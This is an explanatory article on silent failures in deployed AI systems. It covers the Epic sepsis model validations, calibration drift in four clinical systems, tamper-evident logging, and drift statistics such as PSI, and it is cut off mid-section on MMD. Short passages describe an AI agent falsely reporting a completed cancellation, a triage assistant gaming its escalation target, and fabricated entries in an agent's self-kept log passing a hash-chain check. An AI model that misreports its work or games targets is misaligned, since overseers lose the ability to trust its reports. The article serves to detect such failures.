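# Silent failure in AI systems: how audits and monitoring make it visible to operators and regulators

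## What silent failure is and why a passed audit can miss it

An AI system fails silently when its outputs become wrong, or worse than they were, while the system keeps running and raises no error. Organisations look for such failures through audits and monitoring. In an audit, people who did not build the system check it against stated criteria. Monitoring is measurement that continues while the system is in use.

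An office spam filter can fail silently. If it crashes, mail stops or junk floods the inbox, and somebody calls the IT department within the hour. But if it starts filing job applications as junk, other mail still arrives, the filter still responds in milliseconds, and the IT department's status page shows no fault. The recruiter sees fewer applications than usual, and the applicants hear nothing and assume the company turned them down.

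No error appears because the software ran normally. It received a message and returned a verdict, but whether the verdict was right depends on a fact outside the software. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) write in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems "fail silently – not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". An early engineering statement of the problem appears in *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide for Google engineers. The tenth of its 43 rules is "Watch for silent failures", and Zinkevich argues that machine learning suffers from them more than other software does. His example is a data table that stops updating. The model goes on making reasonable predictions from stale data and gets worse only gradually. Google's app store, Play, once used a table that was six months out of date, and the size of the loss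 became clear only when refreshing the table raised the rate of app installs by 2 percent.

### Who can see what

The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The operator is the organisation that uses it and is responsible for its outcomes (the "deployer" in EU law). A provider knows the training data and when it has changed the model, but it seldom learns how the cases turned out. An operator sees the outputs and eventually some of the outcomes, but if it bought the system, it may know little about how the system produces those outputs. An auditor sees whatever the provider and the operator hand over, for as long as the audit lasts. A regulator mostly sees what the law requires companies to file and what people complain about. The person affected, here the job applicant, sees one result, has nothing to compare it with, and often does not know that a model was involved.

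*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and on 87 papers. Many of the complaints concerned the split between developers and operators. A model's developer does not know how people use it unless an operator monitors that use and passes the information back, which privacy promises to business customers may forbid.

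Operators also don't monitor everything they could. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and industry, a small sample. Six groups tracked summary figures of their model's predictions, but only four tracked outcomes. A team that tracks only predictions would know what share of mail the filter marks as junk, but not how much of it was junk.

### Where silent failures come from

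There are four main sources.

- The world changes. A pandemic fills a hospital with patients unlike those from whose records a model learned.
- The data pipeline or the serving software changes. In another of Zinkevich's examples, an input that was present in 90 percent of cases suddenly drops to 60 percent; Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, has published two postmortems on quality losses in its own service.
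- The model misreports its own work. Someone asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to cancel a contract, and the agent reports a cancellation that never went through, which is a false success.
- The test that should reveal the failure is broken. Evaluators score a medical model on predictions it made after doctors had begun treatment, and so give it credit for what the doctors already knew.

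Changes in the world or in the pipeline usually leave some trace in the data, but a false report or a broken test can leave every figure looking normal because the figures themselves are wrong.

### Labels, drift and two kinds of accuracy

A label is the right answer for a case, such as whether a message was junk. People often learn it late. The label delay is the time between the system's output and the moment someone learns the label. For the spam filter, it lasts until the recruiter opens the junk folder, and for a loan it can last years. Sometimes the system's own action prevents anyone from ever learning the label. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant does not find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

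Drift is a change over time, and its two forms need different checks. Let *x* be the inputs and *y* the right answer. In input drift, the distribution P(*x*) changes, as when the company opens an office in Lisbon and Portuguese mail starts to arrive. In concept drift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, as when delivery notices look the same as before but now come from fraudsters instead of couriers. A team that records the inputs can detect input drift without labels. If only the right answers change, an unchanged model keeps producing the same mix of outputs, so no statistic of inputs and outputs can reveal the failure, and the team has to obtain labels. Visible drift also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Leest and colleagues point out that a team cannot tell from the origin or size of a change whether to step in.

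Accuracy also has two parts, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20 percent should fall ill. A model can lose calibration without losing discrimination. Suppose a software change halves every score. AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but a hospital that raises an alert at 20 percent now alerts only for patients who would previously have scored at least 40 percent. An audit that measured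 only discrimination would pass this model even though the hospital might have lost most of its alerts.

Checks on a system have their own error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a check catches, and a false alarm is a warning when nothing relevant is wrong. Setting a check to go off more easily raises both its sensitivity and its number of false alarms. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even for a decent check. If 10 out of 1,000 days contain a real failure, a check that catches nine of them but also goes off on 5 percent of the good days will produce nine true alarms and about 50 false ones. The same arithmetic applies to medical alerts, with sick patients in place of failures.

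### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection. It damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

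In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of the sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They studied adults admitted to Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, puts the total at 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations. Using criteria close to those of the US public health authorities, they found sepsis in 2,552 hospitalisations, about 7 percent. They excluded scores the model had produced after a clinician had already intervened, and the remaining scores gave an AUROC of 0.63.

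At an alert threshold of 6, within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 18 percent of the 38,455 hospitalisations, or roughly 6,900. Of these, 843 (12 percent) involved sepsis, so a hospital would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case. The model raised no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent). The researchers also found that it was poorly calibrated.

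In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says the provider's figure and the outside figure differed so much because Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, and it missed part of what they missed. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides defined the condition and its timing differently. Nothing in the Michigan data suggests that the model had ever been better. It passed a test that did not measure what hospitals cared about, and a nurse looking at the scores on a ward could not have noticed this.

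Epic disputed the study, telling Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Epic said that in real use the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had considered this benefit small, since 183 is 7 percent of 2,552. The low threshold could explain some of the false alarms, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also conceded that a higher threshold would miss more patients.

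A second Michigan study tested how accurate the model was before doctors had acted. It covered 77,000 hospitalised adults, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that accuracy was 62 percent on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 53 percent, little better than a coin toss, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In the same article, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says she suspects that some of the model's inputs encode the clinicians' own suspicion. A test order, for example, reflects a doctor's concern about the patient. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published good effects on patients.

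The model's performance also varied by hospital. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, it did worse where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the outside validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. So Epic's original figure held in some places, but a hospital that relied on it could not know whether it was one of them.

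Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3), and lets each hospital retrain it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an external test, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They measured an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, which supports Epic's current claim of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. But the score threshold at which the new model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, and at those thresholds only 13 to 26 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

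The result still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUROC for the same scores was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis. Using blood cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff caused no such drop, and Wong and Currey's team saw only a small drop with a related method, so the old problem seems smaller in the second version but not gone. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025.

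### Time to detection and the price of watching

A crash limits the harm because the system stops producing outputs, but the harm from a silent failure grows until someone finds it. If a system decides *n* cases a day and its error rate rises by *d*, then after *T* days it will have made *n* × *d* × *T* extra errors. At 1,000 cases a day, a rise from 2 to 5 percent causes 210 extra errors if someone notices after a week and about 5,500 if nobody notices for six months.

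An audit at one date does little to shorten *T*, because it covers only the past. The patients in Michigan's 2021 validation had entered hospital by October 2019. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the same hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases at four health systems. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent, and the number of alerts per day rose by 43 percent although the hospitals held 35 percent fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so the extra alerts may have been partly right, but a validation on patients from 2019 could not have shown whether they were.

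Even with repeated audits, a failure can go undetected for a long time. If audits are yearly and a failure begins at a random time between them, the next audit is six months away on average. If each audit has an even chance of catching the failure, independently of the others, the average time to detection is 18 months. An audit with a fixed blind spot, such as one that tests predictions made after treatment, will miss a failure in that blind spot every year. There is little evidence from systems in use, at least in medicine. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after the development stage and found 18 that met their criteria, only some of which followed a live system.

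Monitoring brings its own burdens, which fall mostly on the operator. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe cited the cost of computing and human reviewers, and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to look for. They also worried about privacy, because a log detailed enough to reconstruct a failure may also contain what a patient told a therapy app. These are practitioners' statements, not measurements, but they explain why an operator might reasonably check a newsletter filter once a year and a sepsis model every week. Staff attention may be the scarcest resource. Every alarm interrupts someone with other work, and people who get mostly false alarms stop responding or, as at Michigan in 2020, turn the alarm off.

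## Deciding what counts as failure and what to record

Someone has to define failure before anyone can count it. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counted as sepsis. A hospital that had already written down its own definition could at least have told whose figure applied to its patients.

### From a claim to a plan

Providers' claims are often too vague to test. Suppose a provider tells a hospital that its risk score identifies patients at risk of deterioration. Some high-scoring patients would get worse even if the scores were random, so no outcome on the wards could prove the claim false. To make it testable, the hospital has to choose an event, a group of patients and a cutoff time for the scores. For example, it could check whether adult inpatients are transferred to intensive care within 24 hours, counting only scores from before a doctor requested the transfer.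 But when intensive care is full, doctors transfer fewer patients, so the model will seem to raise more false alerts even though the patients on the wards are just as sick.

The hospital then needs a measure, a threshold, a reporting interval, a named owner and an action. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework in use at Stanford Health Care that works this way. Each monitoring plan states which metrics staff measure, when they review them, who has to act on a change and what that person does. For the invented hospital, part of the plan might look like this:

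| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Interval | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated risk of 20% means about 20% | Share of patients scored near 20% who go to intensive care within 24 hours | Below 15% or above 25% | Monthly | Data scientist | Check inputs, then recalibrate |
| Alerts come before the emergency | Share of transfers with an alert at least two hours earlier | Below 60% | Monthly | Head of the rapid response team | Review every missed case |
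| The model receives its inputs | Share of expected input fields missing at the moment of scoring | Twice the level during validation | Daily | IT lead | Find the broken feed and warn the wards |

The threshold has to allow for chance. If 400 patients a month score near 20 percent and the true rate is 20 percent, the standard error of the monthly figure is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 points. A limit of 5 points in either direction will then be crossed by chance about once in 80 months. With 100 patients the standard error is 4 points, and the same limit gives a false alarm about one month in five. A small hospital therefore has to accept a wider limit or report quarterly. The reporting interval also can't usefully be shorter than the label delay.

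A single target can reward the wrong behaviour. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for AI agents, gives the example of a triage assistant that a clinical governance board reviews every 14 days. One target for the assistant is that clinicians later judge 90 percent of its escalations justified. The assistant could meet this target by escalating only obvious emergencies, so the board would also have to count the emergencies that the assistant failed to escalate.

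Few hospitals can copy the provider's monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and devices, included a plan for surveillance after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1 percent of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer recalls that nobody monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the first rule was to check at least once a year.

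People named as responsible for monitoring also need time to do it. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) offers a checklist that pairs each item with an accountable role. It sets a minimum of five days a week of cover for alert review and limits the backlog to two weeks. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) acknowledges that no off-the-shelf tool yet tracks performance continuously and by patient group, but it still wants health systems to require a fixed monitoring schedule, named metrics and thresholds.

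### Four systems that nobody changed

The first row of the plan concerns calibration, which analysts usually summarise with two numbers. They take cases with known outcomes and fit

logit(true risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(stated risk)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too spread out, so that the model exaggerates the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients.

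In *Validation is not enough*, a study in *PLOS Digital Health*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked both numbers in four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts which inpatients will move to intensive care within 24 hours, as the invented hospital's score does. System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR images to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Together the systems made about 1.8 million predictions. All four had met their acceptance criteria before launch, and nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during the study. The table gives each figure for the validation data, the first six months of use and the period after that.

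| System | Label delay | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

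AUROC and slope have different scales, so a fall of 0.13 in slope is not necessarily worse than a fall of 0.01 in AUROC. It helps to compare each fall with the uncertainty in that measure. In System A's first six months, the confidence interval for AUROC (0.79 to 0.82) still overlapped the one from validation (0.81 to 0.83), but the interval for slope (0.82 to 0.94) was entirely below its validation interval (0.97 to 1.05). A team that watched only AUROC would have seen nothing unusual during those six months. System D had the smallest loss of slope and the largest loss of AUROC, so a team that watched only calibration would have underestimated its decline.

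Kopanitsa does not specify whether System A's later intercept (−0.36) and slope (0.71) come from one joint fit, which affects what they mean for a patient. If they do come from a joint fit, a stated risk of 80 percent corresponds to a true risk of about 65 percent, because logit(0.8) is 1.39 and 0.71 × 1.39 − 0.36 gives 0.62, the logit of 0.65. A stated 20 percent would mean about 21 percent, and a stated 5 percent would mean about 8 percent. A hospital that raises alerts at 20 percent would see little difference, but a doctor who relied on a stated 5 percent to move a patient to a quieter ward would underestimate the danger.

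Many analysts estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1, to learn whether a model's risks are too high or too low on average. If −0.36 is interpreted as that kind of intercept, System A overstated risk overall, and correcting with the intercept alone would change a stated 5 percent to 3.5 percent instead of 8. For low-risk patients, one interpretation therefore implies that the system overstated risk, and the other that it understated risk. So the hospital's monthly report should include the fitting method, and preferably a plot of stated against observed risk.

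### Missing inputs as a warning

Kopanitsa also tested which other changes accompanied the loss of calibration. Some of the indicators were telemetry (automatic records of how the service runs), such as the share of missing inputs and the delay before data arrive, and others described the patients. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, which put the indicators on a common scale. A negative value means the calibration slope tended to be lower when the indicator was higher.

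| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data latency | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
| Change in available inputs | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |
| How common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |

\* The confidence interval includes zero.

In models that left out one system at a time, telemetry also added more to the explained share of variance (0.21 to 0.28) than the population measures did (0.05 to 0.07). In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and documentation that staff had not yet completed, a pattern that makes sense clinically.

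But this is one author's observational study of anonymised systems in one organisation, so outsiders can't identify the systems or repeat the analysis. The regressions use monthly figures, with at most 24 data points per system. Over such a short period, two quantities that steadily rise or fall will correlate whatever the cause. The pooled model includes a term for time, which should remove part of this problem. Kopanitsa excluded systems that staff had retrained or retuned, so the sample contains only systems that nobody repaired. Kopanitsa also describes telemetry as changing before or alongside performance, but gives no lead time in days or weeks.

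The model can also look overconfident because it helped. If ward staff respond to high scores and keep those patients out of intensive care, fewer high-scoring patients will have the predicted event. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. Participants told Leest and colleagues that some companies avoid the problem by producing predictions for a small share of cases and not acting on them. Others said that regulation or business risk ruled this out, and a hospital would find it even harder to justify for patients in danger.

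A rise in missing inputs doesn't prove that the hospital's score has failed, but it is a reason to investigate. The hospital can easily detect the rise when it computes the scores, before anyone knows which patients will deteriorate.

### Groups that disappear in an average

The plan above can also miss a failure that affects only a small group of patients, because all its measures cover the whole hospital. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent for a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, and stays at 90 percent for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points (0.05 × 30), to 88.5 percent.

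Chance can easily hide a change of that size. If the hospital checks 1,000 cases a month, the standard error of overall accuracy is about 1 point, so a drop of 1.5 points could be ordinary monthly variation. Only 50 of those cases come from the affected group, so the standard error for its accuracy is about 4 points, but its accuracy has dropped by 30 points. The failure is much easier to detect in this smaller sample because the results aren't averaged with those of other patients.

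The hospital therefore needs a fourth row in its plan, with the same measures split by ward, age band and perhaps language. It should limit how finely it splits them. If it tests 20 groups and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, reports will average one false alarm each, and the data scientist will learn almost nothing from a group with five patients a month.

Teams in four of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups tracked figures by segment, such as country or type of customer. This also helped one team narrow down the cause of a shift in its model's outputs. False positives had risen in some segments and false negatives in others. Because every segment had changed, an internal fault seemed more likely than a change among customers. The cause was an outage in an upstream service.

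A team can only split its results by what it has recorded. If the log leaves out the ward, nobody can later check whether the score failed on a particular ward.

### The record of one decision

Suppose a patient deteriorates without an alert, and someone from outside the hospital has to work out why. That person would need the following for the score in question:

- the input, exactly as the model received it at that moment
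- the output, including the raw score and whether staff saw an alert
- the version of the model, and for a language model also the version of the prompt (the standing instructions that go in with each request)
- the settings, such as the alert threshold or, for a language model, how much randomness it may use in choosing words
- any tool calls, meaning an agent's requests to other software, and what came back
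- what the staff did, including whether someone overrode the system
- what happened to the patient, added later under the same case number

The most important words in the first item are "at that moment". A laboratory result that was pending at 3 a.m. may be in the patient's record by noon. An investigator who then rebuilds the input from the record will give the model a value it didn't have at the time, get a sensible score and conclude that nothing went wrong. Leest and colleagues describe a similar problem in companies, where some faults appeared in the inputs the model received but not in the stored tables behind them.

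*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs, system states and errors in a searchable form with synchronised timestamps. Without synchronised timestamps, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an alert came before or after a nurse's action. Another reason to store a language model's output is that the same request can produce a different answer the next time. A description of the model cannot replace these records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that model cards, the standard fact sheets about models, describe a model at one point in time, whereas an investigator needs to know which version was running on a particular night.

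Override records are useful evidence about a single case, but it is less clear that they reveal a failing system, because doctors may override an alert when they are busy as well as when it is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists clusters of clinician overrides among the signals that senior clinicians should review weekly or monthly and after any incident or update. In Kopanitsa's data, however, alert acknowledgements and overrides had almost no association with calibration in the two systems that recorded them (−0.07 and −0.06, both compatible with zero).

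### What teams record and what they leave out

Most teams keep only part of such a record. Data faults were the main kind of failure in six of Leest and colleagues' seven focus groups. Five groups summarised the inputs their models received, for instance by counting empty fields, and four tracked the actions that followed from the predictions. Only two kept a map of how data flowed from source to model, and one recorded the version of the rules that turned predictions into decisions.

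Teams lost time because the versions and maps were missing. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the intake of source data. Another took several months to notice that a filter had been dropping a quarter of its data. Often the information existed, but nobody had connected it to the alarms. One participant said the team tracked versions but had no automatic way to compare the dates of changes with the dates of shifts in the outputs. For the hospital's score, that comparison would be easy to automate by marking every software update on the chart of missing inputs.

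Teams also left much of what they knew about correct output unwritten. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said, meaning that people report outputs that look odd. This catches only errors that look odd to someone. These are practitioners' own accounts, which the researchers did not check against dashboards or incident tickets.

Rao and colleagues give a wider picture of what an operator might have to record. They divide monitoring into six categories, each of which has a counterpart at the hospital:

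| Category | Example for the risk score |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether stated risks still match outcomes |
| Operational | Whether scores arrive on time |
| Human factors | Whether nurses understand and use the alerts |
| Security | Whether someone can tamper with the inputs |
| Compliance | Whether the hospital's use follows the law and its contracts |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether patients as a whole are better off |

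The plan so far covers the first category and some of the second. The data for the others sit in different places, and the workshop participants named fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier. At the hospital, the laboratory system, the model's server and the alert app may each use a different patient number and clock in its log. A shared case number and synchronised clocks would let the hospital join these logs. AI agents make the problem harder, since messages between machines take time and no one can capture the state of every agent at the same instant. Participants also complained that teams lacked agreed baselines and limits for deviation, and that they made too little use of telemetry to learn how people work with a system.

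### Logs that reveal tampering

A complete log is of little use to an outsider if the hospital could have edited it after the patient died. Engineers guard against this with a hash, a short code that a program computes from any piece of data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries the hash of the one before:

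hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, *i*, contents of entry *i*)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses this scheme with the common hash function SHA-256. Suppose someone at the hospital changes the stated risk in entry 500 from 35 to 15 percent, so that the missing alert looks correct. The hash of entry 500 will no longer match the copy in entry 501, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

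An administrator with full access could get around this by recomputing every hash from entry 500 onwards. The usual defence is to deposit the latest hash at regular intervals with a party or register the administrator does not control, such as an auditor or a public register. After that, nobody can alter the earlier entries without contradicting the deposited hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that an agent log kept within the operator's own domain may show tampering but does not remove the need to trust the operator. The technique is older than AI, and standards for it are being developed. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions a draft at the IETF, which sets internet standards, for hash-chained records of AI agents. The draft also maps these records to the EU's logging rules.

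A hash chain protects only the entries that were written to the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on logs that the software running an agent kept about itself. The experimenters inserted 28 omissions and fabrications, and a hash chain over the log flagged none of them, because a false entry still gets a valid hash and an omitted event never enters the chain. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The hospital could get a similar check with little effort from its patient-record system, which receives the scores. If that system received 2,000 scores on Tuesday and the model's log contains 1,950, then 50 are missing from the log, even if its hash chain is intact.

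### Privacy and storage

A log can still identify patients after their names are removed. Rao and colleagues cite work on AI agents in which timestamps and details of activity could help a third party identify the user. On a ward, a transfer to intensive care at 3:10 a.m. on a known date probably belongs to one patient. Storage is a smaller problem for a risk score. System A's 1.24 million predictions would take up about 12 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. Scans and long agent transcripts need far more space, but a hospital can log a hash of each scan and leave the scan itself in its archive, if the archive keeps it long enough.

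Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and computes the chain from hashes of them together with the decisions. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording this, and the chain still verifies. If the contents are short, such as a blood group, anyone can recover them from a plain hash by hashing every possible value. Mixing a secret random value into each hash, and deleting it along with the contents, prevents this.

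After that deletion, an auditor can still prove that the model made a decision on a certain date, but can no longer find out whether a laboratory value was missing. The retention period therefore has to fit the audit schedule. The triage example in *Policy Cards* keeps logs for 365 days. If a hospital with that rule audited yearly and took three months to investigate, the contents from the first quarter of the audited year would be gone before the investigators finished. Allowing for a label delay of up to two months as well, the hospital would have to keep contents for about 17 months. With quarterly audits, it could delete them after eight months.

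## Detecting changed inputs and outputs before the right answers are known

A hospital that predicts transfers to intensive care learns the right answers within days, but a bank may wait a year to find out which borrowers defaulted. In the meantime, both can compare the model's inputs and scores with those from a period when the model worked. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry works, describes how teams use drift, meaning a change in these inputs or scores, as a stand-in for accuracy when they don't have the right answers.

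### Impossible values and shifted ones

The checks that take the least effort look at single records. A schema lists the fields a record should contain, the type of each field and the values it may take. A program can then reject a record with text where a number belongs, or with a patient aged 430. Counting missing values also takes almost no effort, and in Kopanitsa's four clinical systems a rise in missing inputs accompanied a loss of calibration. Operators don't have to write schemas for hundreds of fields by hand. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) names TensorFlow Data Validation as a mature tool that learns schemas from the data.

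These checks miss values that are wrong but possible. Suppose an update makes the hospital's scales report pounds instead of kilograms. A patient who weighs 70 kilograms now has a recorded weight of 154, which is high but not absurd. To notice the error, the hospital has to compare the new weights as a group with the old ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one variable. For every value *z*, it takes the share of old cases at or below *z* and the share of new cases at or below *z*, and it reports the largest gap:

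*D* = max |F_old(*z*) − F_new(*z*)|

If half of the earlier patients weighed 75 kilograms or less, and only 2 percent of the new records show 75 or less, *D* is at least 0.48. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. Analysts usually raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5 percent.

With enough data, the test reacts to trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical bank where 50 percent of 100,000 customers were men when it built its credit model and 50.5 percent of another 100,000 are men now. The p-value is 0.15 percent, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although hardly any banker would care about the difference. Banks often have samples this large. Some loan-loss departments rescore every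 customer monthly, which can mean millions of scores.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI) instead. An analyst divides a variable into groups and compares each group's share of cases then and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a bank's applicants used to be 50 percent salaried, 30 percent self-employed and 20 percent without regular income, and the shares are now 40, 30 and 30 percent.

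| Group | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Self-employed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| No regular income | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The bank would therefore do nothing, although a tenth of its applicants have moved between groups and the riskiest group has grown by half.

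du Pisanie and colleagues trace these lines to a text on credit scoring by Lewis, and they call them rules of thumb that are hard to justify statistically. The lines ignore both the number of cases and the number of groups. If the old shares are exact and nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of new cases roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With ten groups and 100 new applicants, chance alone pushes the index above 0.1 about one time in three. With three groups and 10,000 applicants, chance pushes it above 0.0006 only one time in 20, so a value of 0.06 is overwhelming evidence of a real change. A small branch using the 0.1 line will investigate noise, and a large bank will ignore real shifts.

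The cut-offs also don't measure harm. If the bank's model gets 5 percent of cases wrong in every group, the shift in the table leaves its error rate at 5 percent. If it instead gets 25 percent wrong among applicants without regular income, its overall error rate rises from 9 to 11 percent. The index is 0.06 in both cases. In an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times (2026), two executives of Think360.ai, a vendor, likewise call a common cut-off for such indices "an industry convention".

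du Pisanie and colleagues discuss measures that are easier to interpret. One adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group, here 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which means that 90 percent of the distribution still overlaps. Another takes the largest relative change in any group, here 50 percent, and lets the bank set a stricter limit for models with more money at stake. Neither measures accuracy, and neither tells the bank why the data changed. If a new lender checks everyone's credit history for a marketing campaign, for example, every customer suddenly has one more credit enquiry on file. A model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk will then raise everybody's score, although nobody has become less likely to repay.

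### Whole records and the model's outputs

Checks on individual variables can all pass even when the records are wrong. Suppose a fault in the hospital's pipeline attaches each patient's laboratory results to the next patient in the table. Almost every record is then wrong, but each column keeps its old distribution because it contains the same values in a different order. The hospital can detect this fault only by comparing combinations of variables.

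One way is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a similarity function *k*, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = mean *k*(old, old) + mean *k*(new, new) − 2 × mean *k*(old, new)

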